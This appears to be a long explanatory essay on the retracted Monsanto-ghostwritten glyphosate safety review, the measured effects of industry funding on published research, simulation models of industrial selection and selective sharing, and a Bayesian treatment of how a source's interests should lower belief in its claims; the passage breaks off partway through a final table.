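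On a Wikipedia discussion page, a user reported that a man at a farmers' meeting in southern France had quoted the accompanying article as saying that glyphosate does not cause cancer. Nobody can check the story, but it illustrates how a farmer might rely on Wikipedia, and Wikipedia on a journal, without Monsanto's name coming up. The review has been cited hundreds of times, but papers that repeat its conclusion without examining the underlying studies add no evidence.

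Mistakes spread in the same way even when nobody has paid for them. In its report on the retraction, Retraction Watch wrote that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, had declared glyphosate "possibly carcinogenic". The agency had used "probably", which is a stronger category. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle then repeated the incorrect sentence on the blog Food Politics (Nestle, 2025).

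Wikipedia's citations of the review have declined since the retraction. But in a quick Google search, AgFunderNews still found a copy on a US National Institutes of Health website that was not marked as retracted. Kaurov said it was unclear how long AI models trained on Wikipedia would take to reflect the retraction. Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, according to a study listed by Retraction Watch in June 2026.

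### The retraction and the campaign to reverse it

Van den Berg's retraction notice mostly concerns authorship. Van den Berg wrote, based on the emails, that Monsanto employees "may have contributed to the writing" without credit as co-authors, and could not tell how much they had influenced the conclusions. He also questioned whether the authors had received undisclosed payment. He objected that their assessment of cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed by 1999. Kroes and Munro had died, and Williams did not reply to the journal's questions. Van den Berg took no position in the notice on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

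Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) responded in *EXCLI Journal* on 14 July with *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. They argue that van den Berg showed neither fraud nor a scientific flaw, and that retracting a paper without either "isn't protection—it is censorship". The emails had been public since 2017, and Borgert and colleagues say that van den Berg did not contact the Monsanto scientists named in the review, or a colleague of Munro's who could have described how the authors worked. They also fear such retractions will discourage academics from working with industry, and they object to applying today's authorship standards to a paper from 2000.

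The signatories have a good answer on the omitted studies. Other manufacturers owned them, so Monsanto could not have handed them over, and the signatories say that the original article disclosed the exclusion. The review's authors therefore weren't cherry-picking, but the exclusion means they based a very confident conclusion about cancer on one company's data. Shaw, who thinks glyphosate is a likely human carcinogen, makes a related objection to the flat statement that Roundup poses no risk.

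The signatories are also right that the notice identifies no specific error in the science. But a review article is valuable mainly for its authors' judgement about which studies matter and what they show together. If readers cannot tell whose judgement they are getting, the review loses much of that value even if every study in it is sound. Guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics allow an editor to retract on such grounds without proving fraud, though neither the hidden authorship nor the retraction makes the review's conclusion false.

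Finally, the signatories argue that later reviews with access to all the data agree with the one from 2000. Two of those reviews are less independent than the editorial suggests. Helmut Greim, a signatory, led one of them, a 2015 analysis of 14 rodent studies, and his co-authors included a Monsanto employee. Williams was lead author of the other, a 2016 summary by four "independent" expert panels, which its journal corrected in 2018. Its co-authors included another signatory, Sir Colin Berry, the pathologist whose paraquat paper did not mention work for Syngenta. The signatories also cite regulators' assessments, which are much stronger support because the agencies examined individual studies themselves.

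In June 2026, the publisher Taylor & Francis was investigating Greim's 2015 review and a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, both published in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) reports that Kaurov considers them more important to regulators than the 2000 review. In the 2015 email, Heydens suggested adding Greim and either Kier or Kirkland to a future paper. That shows how Monsanto thought of them, but not who wrote their earlier papers.

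The authors deny ghostwriting, and Kirkland pointed to a statement in the 2013 paper that he and Kier had "sole responsibility for the writing and content". Bayer called the allegations "absurd" and noted that Greim's paper openly listed the Monsanto employee as an author, which distinguishes it from the 2000 review. The evidence against the 2013 paper appears stronger. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) relays a *Mother Jones* report on an internal EPA memo. According to the magazine, the memo shows that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper but kept relying on it without telling the public.

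Van den Berg has refused to reinstate the 2000 review. He told Retraction Watch that the decision was fully independent and called any suggestion otherwise "mud smearing and bullying".

### Who paid the people on each side

Just over half of the 66 signatories give a university or research institute as their affiliation. Many of the others work in industry or for consultancies that serve it. Two work or have worked for the Dow Chemical Company and five for the consultancy Exponent, and one is a senior vice-president of the American Cleaning Institute, a trade association. Ten disclosed employment, consulting or legal and regulatory work connected with glyphosate in the previous five years. The other 56 said they had nothing to disclose.

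These declarations omit ties that might matter to a reader. Greim declared nothing, although the editorial relies on Greim's own paper. Peter Boogaard edits *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, and Roger McClellan edited it until 2025, so both have a stake in the reputation of the journal that published the two papers under investigation. Their posts appear under affiliations but not under interests. Gio Gori edited *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* from 2002 to 2009. According to *Monsanto's Ghostwriting to Influence Science and Media*, the Tobacco Institute paid Gori $30,077 in 1991 to write a paper on tobacco smoke, which the same journal published.

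Borgert has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer, but told Undark that Monsanto's scientists were "scrupulously kept out" of the editorial. After the interview, he said he hoped Bayer or another body would cover the open-access fee of more than $6,400 at *Archives of Toxicology*, which had accepted an earlier version. He later withdrew the editorial from that journal, and the published version does not mention any such payment. It discloses that AI assembled the authors' summaries into a first draft.

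Borgert argues more broadly that everyone has interests, and that academics win grants and publications by finding harm. The version of the editorial he posted in April listed "myriad potential conflicts of interest" for its authors, including political and religious ones. Academic incentives are real. When the environmental scientist Melanie Kah commented on the retraction, she declared an interest in publishing papers that attract attention and grants. But a declaration that covers everyone does not help a reader distinguish a manufacturer's consultant from someone with no connection to the manufacturer. The July version replaced the passage with specific ties.

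On the other side, the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation, supported Kaurov and Oreskes' study through a grant led by Oreskes. Kaurov disclosed this and declared no financial interest in agriculture or pesticides. The signatories say the fund has links to litigation campaigns against industry. They also complain that van den Berg's notice did not mention his contacts with the two researchers. Jason MacLean, who joined Kaurov and Oreskes in seeking to have the two later papers retracted, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

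The foundation's money may have affected which company's ghostwriting the researchers chose to study and how strongly they described its influence. It could not have affected the emails, which the lawsuit had made public years earlier, and anyone can count the citations. The signatories' ties likewise do not change what regulators concluded. Those ties matter more when the signatories call the evidence of ghostwriting weak, because readers have to trust their judgement on that.

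### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

IARC classified glyphosate in 2015 as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA concluded in 2017 that it was "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". It lists regulators in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and Europe that agree. According to the EPA, IARC considers whether a substance can cause cancer under any conditions, while the EPA considers the exposures it expects in practice.

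That explains only part of the disagreement, because the experts also weigh the same studies differently. The European Chemicals Agency's risk assessment committee also judges the hazard itself, and in 2022 it decided that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification. Food Safety magazine reported that the committee kept that position on 8 September 2026 after considering a large rodent study from the Ramazzini Institute.

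In November 2026 the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences released two reviews of the evidence and a summary. The summary concludes that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", though the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, stressed the possible link to cancer in its press release *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026). *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) stresses the small and inconsistent effects, and notes that the two human studies the institute rated highest found no association with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. The summary's caution is notable because the institute belongs to the health department headed by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was a lawyer for plaintiffs suing Monsanto in 2017.

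The EPA has not made a final decision in its periodic review of glyphosate, which farmers can still use. A federal appeals court struck down the human-health part of the agency's interim decision in 2022, and the agency then withdrew the rest. In August 2026 the agency expected to finish a new health assessment late that year, but in September Neeley (2026) reported in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* that it was expected in early 2027. The agency says that the retraction has "no impact" on its assessment and that it does not intend to rely on the retracted review. On 5 December PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided.

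In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked thousands of lawsuits alleging that Roundup's maker had failed to warn users about cancer, but it did not settle the scientific question either (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*). The ruling may make other ghostwritten papers harder to find. John Ioannidis of Stanford University told AFP, in a report carried by Seed Daily, that such papers are "very difficult to unearth" without going deep into litigation.

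### What a careful model could have known

The table gives the public evidence on each question at four dates, as a language model with good search tools could have found it.

| Date | Who wrote the review | Whether glyphosate causes cancer | How a careful answer could have used the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Three outside scientists had signed it. The acknowledgements revealed Monsanto's help, but not any drafting. | An international panel on pesticide residues had reached a similar conclusion to the review's in 2004. IARC had not yet classified glyphosate. | As a summary prepared with the manufacturer's help |
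| 2018 | A Monsanto executive's email said the company had done the writing. Bayer disputed this, and Williams' college had found no evidence of it. The journal had not acted. | IARC said "probably carcinogenic". The EPA and European agencies disagreed. | With a mention of the emails, and with regulators' own assessments as the evidence on safety |
| 2024 | The evidence was the same as in 2018. The journal had still not retracted the review, and new official guidelines cited it without a warning. | European agencies had reaffirmed their view in 2022 and 2023. The EPA had withdrawn its interim decision. | As in 2018, though a model that checked only for a retraction would have missed the problem |
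| Late 2026 | The journal had retracted the review over authorship and other concerns, and 66 researchers wanted it back. The publisher of two related papers had opened an investigation. | The European committee had kept its position. A US institute said glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", and the EPA's new assessment was pending. | As an example of disputed authorship, but not as evidence that glyphosate is safe or that it causes cancer |

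## What industry money does to published findings

The glyphosate review is a single paper with an unusually full record behind it. To learn whether sponsored research in general favours its sponsors, researchers gather many studies of similar products, sort them by who paid, and count how often each group favours the product. If the sponsored studies do so more often, the difference is the funding effect. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane's 2017 synthesis on drugs and medical devices, combined 75 of them, covering more than 8,000 trials. Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence.

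The method depends on disclosure. A study with hidden funding ends up in the independent group, and if it favours its sponsor, it makes the funding effect look smaller than it is.

### The size of the effect

In the Cochrane synthesis, sponsored studies reported favourable results on efficacy 1.27 times as often as other studies. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.17 to 1.37. If half of independent trials favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of sponsored trials did. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The results on harms are inconclusive because only four papers covered them and the interval is wide (0.64 to 2.93).

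For drugs and devices, the effect of sponsorship is already present in the results, and the write-up seems to add to it. Across six papers that checked whether studies' conclusions agreed with their own results, Cochrane found agreement 17% less often in sponsored studies than in others, though the confidence interval nearly included no difference. Someone who reads only the last sentence of an abstract gets both distortions.

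Prominent recent trials with industry funding still usually favour their sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 such trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. These figures include no trials without industry money, so they do not measure how much the funding affected the results.

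The largest effect on record comes from tobacco research. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors rated the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those were by authors with tobacco industry ties. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, only industry ties predicted a review's conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 88 times as high when an author had such ties. The confidence interval runs from 16 to 477, so the exact size is very uncertain, but even the lower end is a very large effect.

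Odds ratios look more dramatic than the ratios Cochrane used. If half of independent trials are favourable, Cochrane's 1.27 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. That is still far below the tobacco figure, probably in part because a review depends more on its authors' judgement than a trial does.

In nutrition, the evidence is weaker than its most quoted number suggests. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues (2007), in *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles*, examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers classified the conclusions without seeing who had funded the work, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times as high with full industry funding as with none, but the confidence interval was wide, from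 1.3 to 45.7.

That width reflects the small number of studies. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, reports that among studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue, none of the 16 funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, against seven of the other 19. So 100% of the industry group and 63% of the others avoided an unfavourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.6. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, nonetheless turn the odds ratio into a statement about likelihood, writing that fully funded studies were "7x more likely" to report favourable conclusions.

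A later meta-analysis, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), pooled eight reports covering 340 studies. Sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as other studies, close to the figure for drugs, but the confidence interval (0.99 to 1.72) just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Two reports tested whether sponsored studies had statistically significant results more often, and neither found a link. One report found that industry-sponsored studies reported smaller effects of soft drinks on energy intake and body weight. These data make a funding effect in nutrition plausible but don't establish it, and they provide little evidence on whether it lies in the results or only in the conclusions.

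### Whether companies simply back likely winners

After years of early tests, a company knows which of its drugs look promising and has little reason to pay for a large trial of one that doesn't. Its trials would then succeed more often even if no one did anything wrong. *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* (Rogus, Ross and Lurie, 2024) mentions this possibility alongside less innocent ones. The Cochrane review says manufacturer sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but comparing trials of different drugs cannot by itself show that sponsorship is the cause.

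Trials of the same drugs under different funders offer a better test. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) collected 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, and compared each trial only with others that tested the same pair of treatments. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

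Paroxetine, another antidepressant, shows how the calculation works. In trials its maker sponsored, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a gap of two points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the gaps, or 14 points. Across all the pairs, a drug's advantage over its comparator averaged 0.35 standard deviations, and the maker's sponsorship added 0.17, or 49% of that average.

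The innocent explanation is partly right. Oostrom found that companies do test more effective drugs, and also that they choose weaker competitors to test them against. Neither practice can explain a gap that remains when trials compare the same drug with the same competitor.

Timing might explain a small part of the effect. Sponsored trials ran about four years earlier than others of the same pair, and a drug that won approval partly through lucky early results would look worse later. Adjusting for years since approval reduced the effect from 0.17 to 0.14, and restricting the data to trials published after approval reduced it by 15%.

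Companies' skill at choosing better drugs is an even weaker explanation for the differences among industry-funded trials. Wyeth and Eli Lilly may both be good at spotting better drugs, but Effexor and Prozac cannot each be better than the other. The effect among these trials was 83% of the average advantage, up from 39% when industry-funded trials were compared with trials that involved no company.

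This evidence covers only psychiatric drugs, mostly antidepressants. The effect for antipsychotics alone was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nobody has shown that sponsorship accounts for half of a drug's apparent advantage in other fields, such as cancer or heart disease.

### How the slant gets in

Standard quality checks do not detect the distortion in sponsored research, because it comes from choices that these checks hardly cover. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, concealed the assignment, followed patients up or reported outcomes. Sponsored studies more often had satisfactory blinding, meaning that patients or researchers did not know who was getting which treatment. A reader or language model that scored each paper on these points would therefore rate sponsored research as highly as the rest or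 slightly higher.

A drug looks better when a trial compares it with a weak competitor, or with a good one at too low a dose. The paper names the competitor and the dose, so a specialist may notice the problem, but checking the blinding will not reveal it. The choice of patients can affect the result in a similar way. A 1996 meta-analysis concluded that the herbal remedy St John's wort was better than placebo for mild to moderate depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then ran a trial in patients with major depression and reported that the herb did not work. According to Oostrom, critics replied that even the herb's advocates did not recommend it for serious depression. Both findings could be correct, but a headline saying that St John's wort does not work would still mislead someone with mild symptoms.

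Researchers can accurately measure one outcome but leave out another that matters more to patients. Merck ran a trial after approval to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. The company withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which counting stomach problems would not have revealed. A reader has to know the disease as well as the rules of trial design to notice a poor choice of outcome.

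**Non-publication.** A company can run several trials and publish only the ones it likes. In Oostrom's data, trials were more likely to be published when a sponsored drug did well, while for unsponsored drugs the relationship was weak. Adding 77 unpublished trials found by the underlying meta-analyses reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more trials are probably missing, since the sample included results for only 23% of 163 comparable trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If companies actually ran four trials for every one in the sample, and the missing ones resembled the 77, the effect would fall by about 90%.

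That last figure rests on strong assumptions, and Oostrom presents it as a rough calculation. By comparison, the design features in the data, such as dose, trial length and patients' ages, accounted for about 4% of the effect, with an interval from −38% to 45%. Unrecorded features might account for more. The effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that researchers had not registered in advance. Other rules and habits changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole decline. But if sponsors' drugs were simply better, there would be no obvious reason for their advantage to shrink when hidden trials became public.

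No inspection of a published paper can reveal its unpublished siblings. Someone has to look in a registry and notice what is missing.

**Interpretation.** Authors can overstate a modest result. This is the easiest distortion to catch in a single trial report, because the results and the conclusion appear in the same document. It is much harder to catch in a review, as the passive-smoking reviews show, because a reader would have to check the underlying studies.

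Industry funding can also affect which questions researchers study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, sorted 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals into five topics. About half the articles had ties to technology companies, many of them undisclosed. These ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms. Even if every one of these papers were right, the literature as a whole would still direct attention to users' behaviour and away from the companies' designs. The companies may not have caused this imbalance, since they may have worked with people who were already studying misinformation. Either way, someone reading only one of the papers would not see it.

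### Industrial selection

Companies can shift a whole field without changing anyone's mind by working with people who already hold views that suit them. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) calls this industrial selection and illustrates it with drugs for irregular heartbeats.

In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs might prevent heart attacks. He warned that the drugs could also make the condition worse, and his group judged them by whether patients survived. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular beats, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less. Drug companies funded those researchers and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference the companies held on how US regulators should evaluate the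 drugs.

Morganroth used the same methods before and after he received industry money. Winkle began testing more rigorously after he noticed potentially deadly side effects, and the companies then cancelled his contracts. They could leave Lown's approach unfunded, without needing to attack it, while the other approach produced more papers, textbooks and expert advisers. By the mid-1980s even researchers without industry funding were using suppression of irregular beats as their measure. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. One estimate is that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

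Holman and Bruner tested whether selection alone could do this by simulating a community of 20 researchers whom money cannot influence. The researchers compare no treatment, which succeeds 50% of the time, with a drug that succeeds 45% of the time. Each researcher uses slightly different methods, which make either option look somewhat better or worse than it is. In every round, they run experiments on whichever option they believe is better, share the data and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

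Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer adopts the methods of one of those who remain. The chance of learning from a particular researcher equals that researcher's share of all the experiments. If 19 researchers remain and each runs 75 experiments a round, each has a 5% chance of training the newcomer. If a company pays for 100 more experiments by one of them, that researcher's chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or 11%.

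The simulated company funded only researchers whose methods made the drug appear to succeed more than 48% of the time. As its funding grew, the community became less likely to settle on the better option, even though no researcher had changed a method or distorted a result. When researchers used identical methods, the company could not select among them, and its money had no such effect.

Adding public money can make matters worse. In one version of the simulation, a public agency funds anyone who runs more than 75 experiments a round. A researcher who can run only 60 alone does not qualify, but with industry funding for 20 more, the same researcher receives public money as well. The community did better when the agency ignored industry-funded work in judging applicants. Holman and Bruner acknowledge that such a rule might be unpopular, and it would also penalise good research that a company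 paid for.

Under the simulation's assumptions, selection alone can mislead an honest community, though the simulation does not show how often this happens. In the heart-drug history, the researchers also had conflicts of interest, so the effect of selection cannot be separated from the effect of those conflicts. Selection does explain why a scientist can truthfully say "the money did not change my views" and still address only part of the concern about industry funding.

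### Selective sharing

A sponsor can also leave the research alone and control which findings people see. In 1954 the tobacco companies' research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed studies favourable to the industry and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and simulates it.

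Scientists in the simulation test a new option that is slightly better than the old one. Policymakers run no experiments, start out sceptical, and update by Bayes' rule after listening to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and passes on only those that make the new option look worse. In many runs, the scientists become almost certain that the new option is better, while the policymakers become almost certain that it is worse.

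A small example shows how honest studies can do this. Suppose a new treatment cures 55% of patients, while the old one is known to cure 50%. Twenty teams each give the new treatment to ten patients and report truthfully what happened. By chance, the results vary about as much as one would expect:

| Patients cured, out of 10 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

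A reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the new treatment cures 55% of patients and that it cures 45%. A cure is 55/45, or 11/9, times as probable at the higher rate, so each cure multiplies the reader's odds in favor of that rate by 11/9, and each failure multiplies them by 9/11. All twenty studies together contain 110 cures and 90 failures. The 20 extra cures multiply the odds by (11/9)²⁰, or about 55, which makes the reader 98% confident that the new treatment is better.

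Now suppose the maker of the old treatment sends the reader only the five studies in which fewer than half the patients recovered. They contain 18 cures and 32 failures. The odds fall to (9/11)¹⁴, about 1 to 17, and the reader's confidence in the better treatment drops to 6%. If the reader also finds four ordinary studies, two with five cures and two with six, it rises only to 12%. Nobody has lied and each study would pass a quality check, but the reader has mistakenly treated five chosen studies as a random sample.

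Small studies give the propagandist more to choose from. In a study of ten patients, there is a 26% chance that fewer than half will be cured, so at least one of twenty such studies will almost certainly have a result the propagandist can send out. If two teams had treated 100 patients each, there would be about a 75% chance that neither study was useful to the company. The same reasoning applies to a sponsor that runs its own experiments and publishes selectively, which Weatherall and colleagues call biased production. With money for 1,000 patients, its best strategy would be to run 1,000 studies of one patient each and publish the 450 or so in which the patient was not cured.

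More research does not necessarily help. If policymakers follow a fixed number of scientists, adding others gives the propagandist more results that point the wrong way by chance, while the policymakers hear no more from the scientists. A long scientific controversy can also do harm. In each round, the scientists' evidence on average multiplies the policymakers' belief in the truth by a number above one, and the propagandist's multiplies it by a number below one. If the product of the two numbers is below one, each further round on average moves the policymakers further from the truth.

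Well-meaning people can produce a milder version of this distortion by trying to be balanced. From 1949 to 1987, US regulators required broadcasters to present controversial subjects in a balanced way. When Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round, the policymakers were slower to accept the truth. A chatbot that fetched one source for each side of a question would present the evidence in the same one-to-one ratio.

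The simulated policymakers never suspect that anyone is filtering the studies they receive. A real reader who suspected this could ask how many other studies there were and how these five were chosen. A registry may hold the answer for recent drug trials, but researchers in many other fields do not have to register their studies.

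## How far a source's interests should lower belief in its claims

A funding effect describes groups of studies, so a reader who knows who paid for a single study still has to decide how much that should count. One answer is that it should not count at all. Rothman (1993), in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, attacked medical journals for demanding that authors declare their financial interests. The title compares these demands to the hunt for communists in 1950s America, when an association alone could ruin a career. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2008) made the same comparison by parodying that era's hearings: "Are you now, or have you ever been, the recipient of funds" from a profit-making institution? It complained that answering yes made even a scientist with a stellar reputation untrustworthy.

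### The genetic fallacy

Judging a claim true or false by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Examples are "Monsanto helped write the review, so glyphosate causes cancer" and "a university paid for the review, so it must be right". Glyphosate's effect on human cells does not depend on who wrote or paid for the review.

Readers rarely observe what glyphosate does to cells. They see a report, and funding changes how likely that report was if the product is safe and how likely it was if the product is harmful. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is right about a person who weighs 70 kilograms, but nobody learns anything from it, because it would show the same number for anyone else. Likewise, a company's report that its product is safe may be true but weak evidence if the company would have published much the same report about a harmful product.

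Reasoning this way doesn't accuse anyone, because a conflict of interest is only a risk of bias. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), part of the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, calls it "not indicative of actual wrongdoing". Rothman's comparison fits better when readers treat a declared interest as proof of bad faith. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* notes that a disclosure can make readers dismissive, though it can also increase their trust.

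The objection holds completely when the reader can check the evidence directly. If a company's mathematician publishes a proof, anyone who has followed every step no longer needs to consider who employs the mathematician. The same is true of the alcohol content a winemaker states once the buyer has measured it.

A drug trial is much harder to check in this way. The reader would need the patients' data, the plan the researchers registered beforehand and a list of the company's other trials of the drug. With only the published tables, a reader can redo the arithmetic but cannot see which trials or outcomes are missing. Cochrane's synthesis found that sponsored trials do at least as well as others on the standard quality checks, so the funder still matters when a trial passes them. The funder matters even more for a review article, because readers rely on its authors' judgement.

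### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability of the report if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the report if the claim is false. A reader multiplies their prior odds for the claim by this ratio to get their updated odds.

Suppose a reader thinks a product is equally likely to be safe or harmful, so the odds are 1 to 1. An independent study would report "no harm" with probability 0.9 if the product is safe and 0.3 if it is harmful, since studies sometimes miss real harms. That report is three times as likely if the product is safe, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the reader's belief that the product is safe rises to 75%. A sponsored study would report "no harm" with probability 0.99 if the product is safe and 0.8 if it is harmful. Its report is only about 1.24 times as likely if the product is safe, so the reader's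 belief rises to only 55%.

| Source of the "no harm" report | Probability if safe | Probability if harmful | Likelihood ratio | Belief in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent study | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Sponsored study | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1.24 | 55% |
| Study with a 40% chance of a hidden sponsor | 0.936 | 0.50 | 1.87 | 65% |

The last row averages the probabilities in the two rows above it, giving the independent study a weight of 0.6 and the sponsored one 0.4. For a harmful product, the average is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.50. Sponsored studies report "no harm" more often, so a reader who sees that result should raise the probability of hidden sponsorship from 40% to about 50%.

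Concealment therefore helps the sponsor and hurts honest researchers. The reader ends up 65% confident in the sponsor's claim, instead of the 55% they would have if they knew about the funding. The reader is also 65% confident in the claim of an independent team that cannot prove its independence, although that team's work justifies 75%.

A report of harm, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from a sponsored study. An independent study would report harm with probability 0.7 if the product is harmful and 0.1 if it is safe, a ratio of 7. For the sponsored study the figures are 0.2 and 0.01, a ratio of 20. Belief that the product is harmful rises to 88% after the independent report and 95% after the sponsor's. This is why the survey that Claude Teague wrote at R.J. Reynolds in 1953 is such persuasive evidence of what cigarette companies knew. Giving every interested source a low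 weight would discard some of the best evidence available.

The advantage depends heavily on the 0.01. If sponsored studies of safe products reported harm by mistake 3% of the time instead of 1%, the ratio for a sponsor's "harm" would fall from 20 to 6.7, slightly below the independent study's, while the ratio for its "no harm" would fall only from 1.24 to 1.21. The case for giving less weight to a sponsor's "no harm" therefore depends less on this assumed rate than the case for giving more weight to its "harm".

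These probabilities are illustrative, and they imply a larger funding effect than researchers usually find. If half of all products are safe, the sponsored studies in the example report "no harm" about 1.5 times as often as the independent ones. Cochrane's ratio for favourable efficacy results was 1.27. Sponsored studies would match that figure if they reported "no harm" with probability 0.95 for safe products and 0.57 for unsafe ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.67 and raising belief in safety to about 63%. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.53 would also match it, but with a likelihood ratio of nearly 1.9. The size of the discount depends on how many of the extra favourable reports concern products that do not deserve them, which a measured funding effect does not show.

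Mistaking sponsored reports for independent ones causes a larger error when a reader combines several of them. Five independent reports of "no harm" have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, which makes the reader 99.6% sure that the product is safe. Five sponsored reports have a combined ratio of 1.2375⁵, or about 2.9, which is slightly weaker evidence than one independent report and leaves the reader 74% sure.

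Even 2.9 may be too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, given the truth about the product, one report's outcome does not help predict the next. A shared funder often breaks that condition. If the company gave all five teams the same insensitive test, the same flaw would affect every result, and the combined ratio would be little higher than the 1.24 for a single report. If the company kept commissioning studies until it had five favourable ones and withheld the rest, it would eventually have five whether the product was safe or not. Their combined ratio would then be 1, and they should not change the reader's belief.

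### Working back from what the speaker wants

The example takes the sponsor's probabilities as given. *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) derives such probabilities from what a speaker stands to gain and how much the speaker cares about the listener. Adjusting belief for these two things is called motivational vigilance.

Suppose a doctor recommends one of two drugs. If the listener takes an action *a*, such as taking drug A, the listener receives a reward R_L(*a*) and the speaker receives R_S(*a*). The speaker tries to bring about a high joint reward:

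R_joint(*a*) = λ × R_L(*a*) + (1 − λ) × R_S(*a*)

λ (lambda) represents the speaker's benevolence on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the speaker considers only personal gain, and at 1 only the listener's good.

To choose what to say, the speaker imagines a naive listener who takes every statement literally. After hearing an utterance *u*, this naive listener would take action *a* with probability π(*a* | *u*). The speaker's probability of choosing *u* is

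P_S(*u*) ∝ exp[ β × Σ R_joint(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*) ]

The sum Σ runs over all the actions open to the listener, so it gives the joint reward the speaker can expect from saying *u*. The exponential function, exp, turns higher expected rewards into higher probabilities, and the sign ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. The number β (beta) measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance, and at β = 0 the speaker chooses at random.

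The real listener is less naive and works backwards, asking in which circumstances the speaker would have said *u*:

P(R_L | *u*) ∝ Σ P_S(*u* | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

Here P(R_S), P(R_L) and P(λ) are the listener's prior beliefs about the speaker's reward, the listener's own reward and the speaker's benevolence. The sum now runs over every combination of the speaker's reward and benevolence that the listener considers possible. The listener still updates by Bayes' rule, with likelihoods that depend on the speaker's motives.

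In a small example, one of two drugs is worth 1 to the patient and the other 0, and the patient has no idea which is better. The naive listener always follows the advice, β is 4, and the doctor says "take drug A". The table shows how strongly the patient then believes that A is better, with and without a reward of 1 from A's maker to the doctor for recommending it.

| Doctor's benevolence (λ) | Doctor receives nothing | A's maker pays the doctor |
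|---|---|---|
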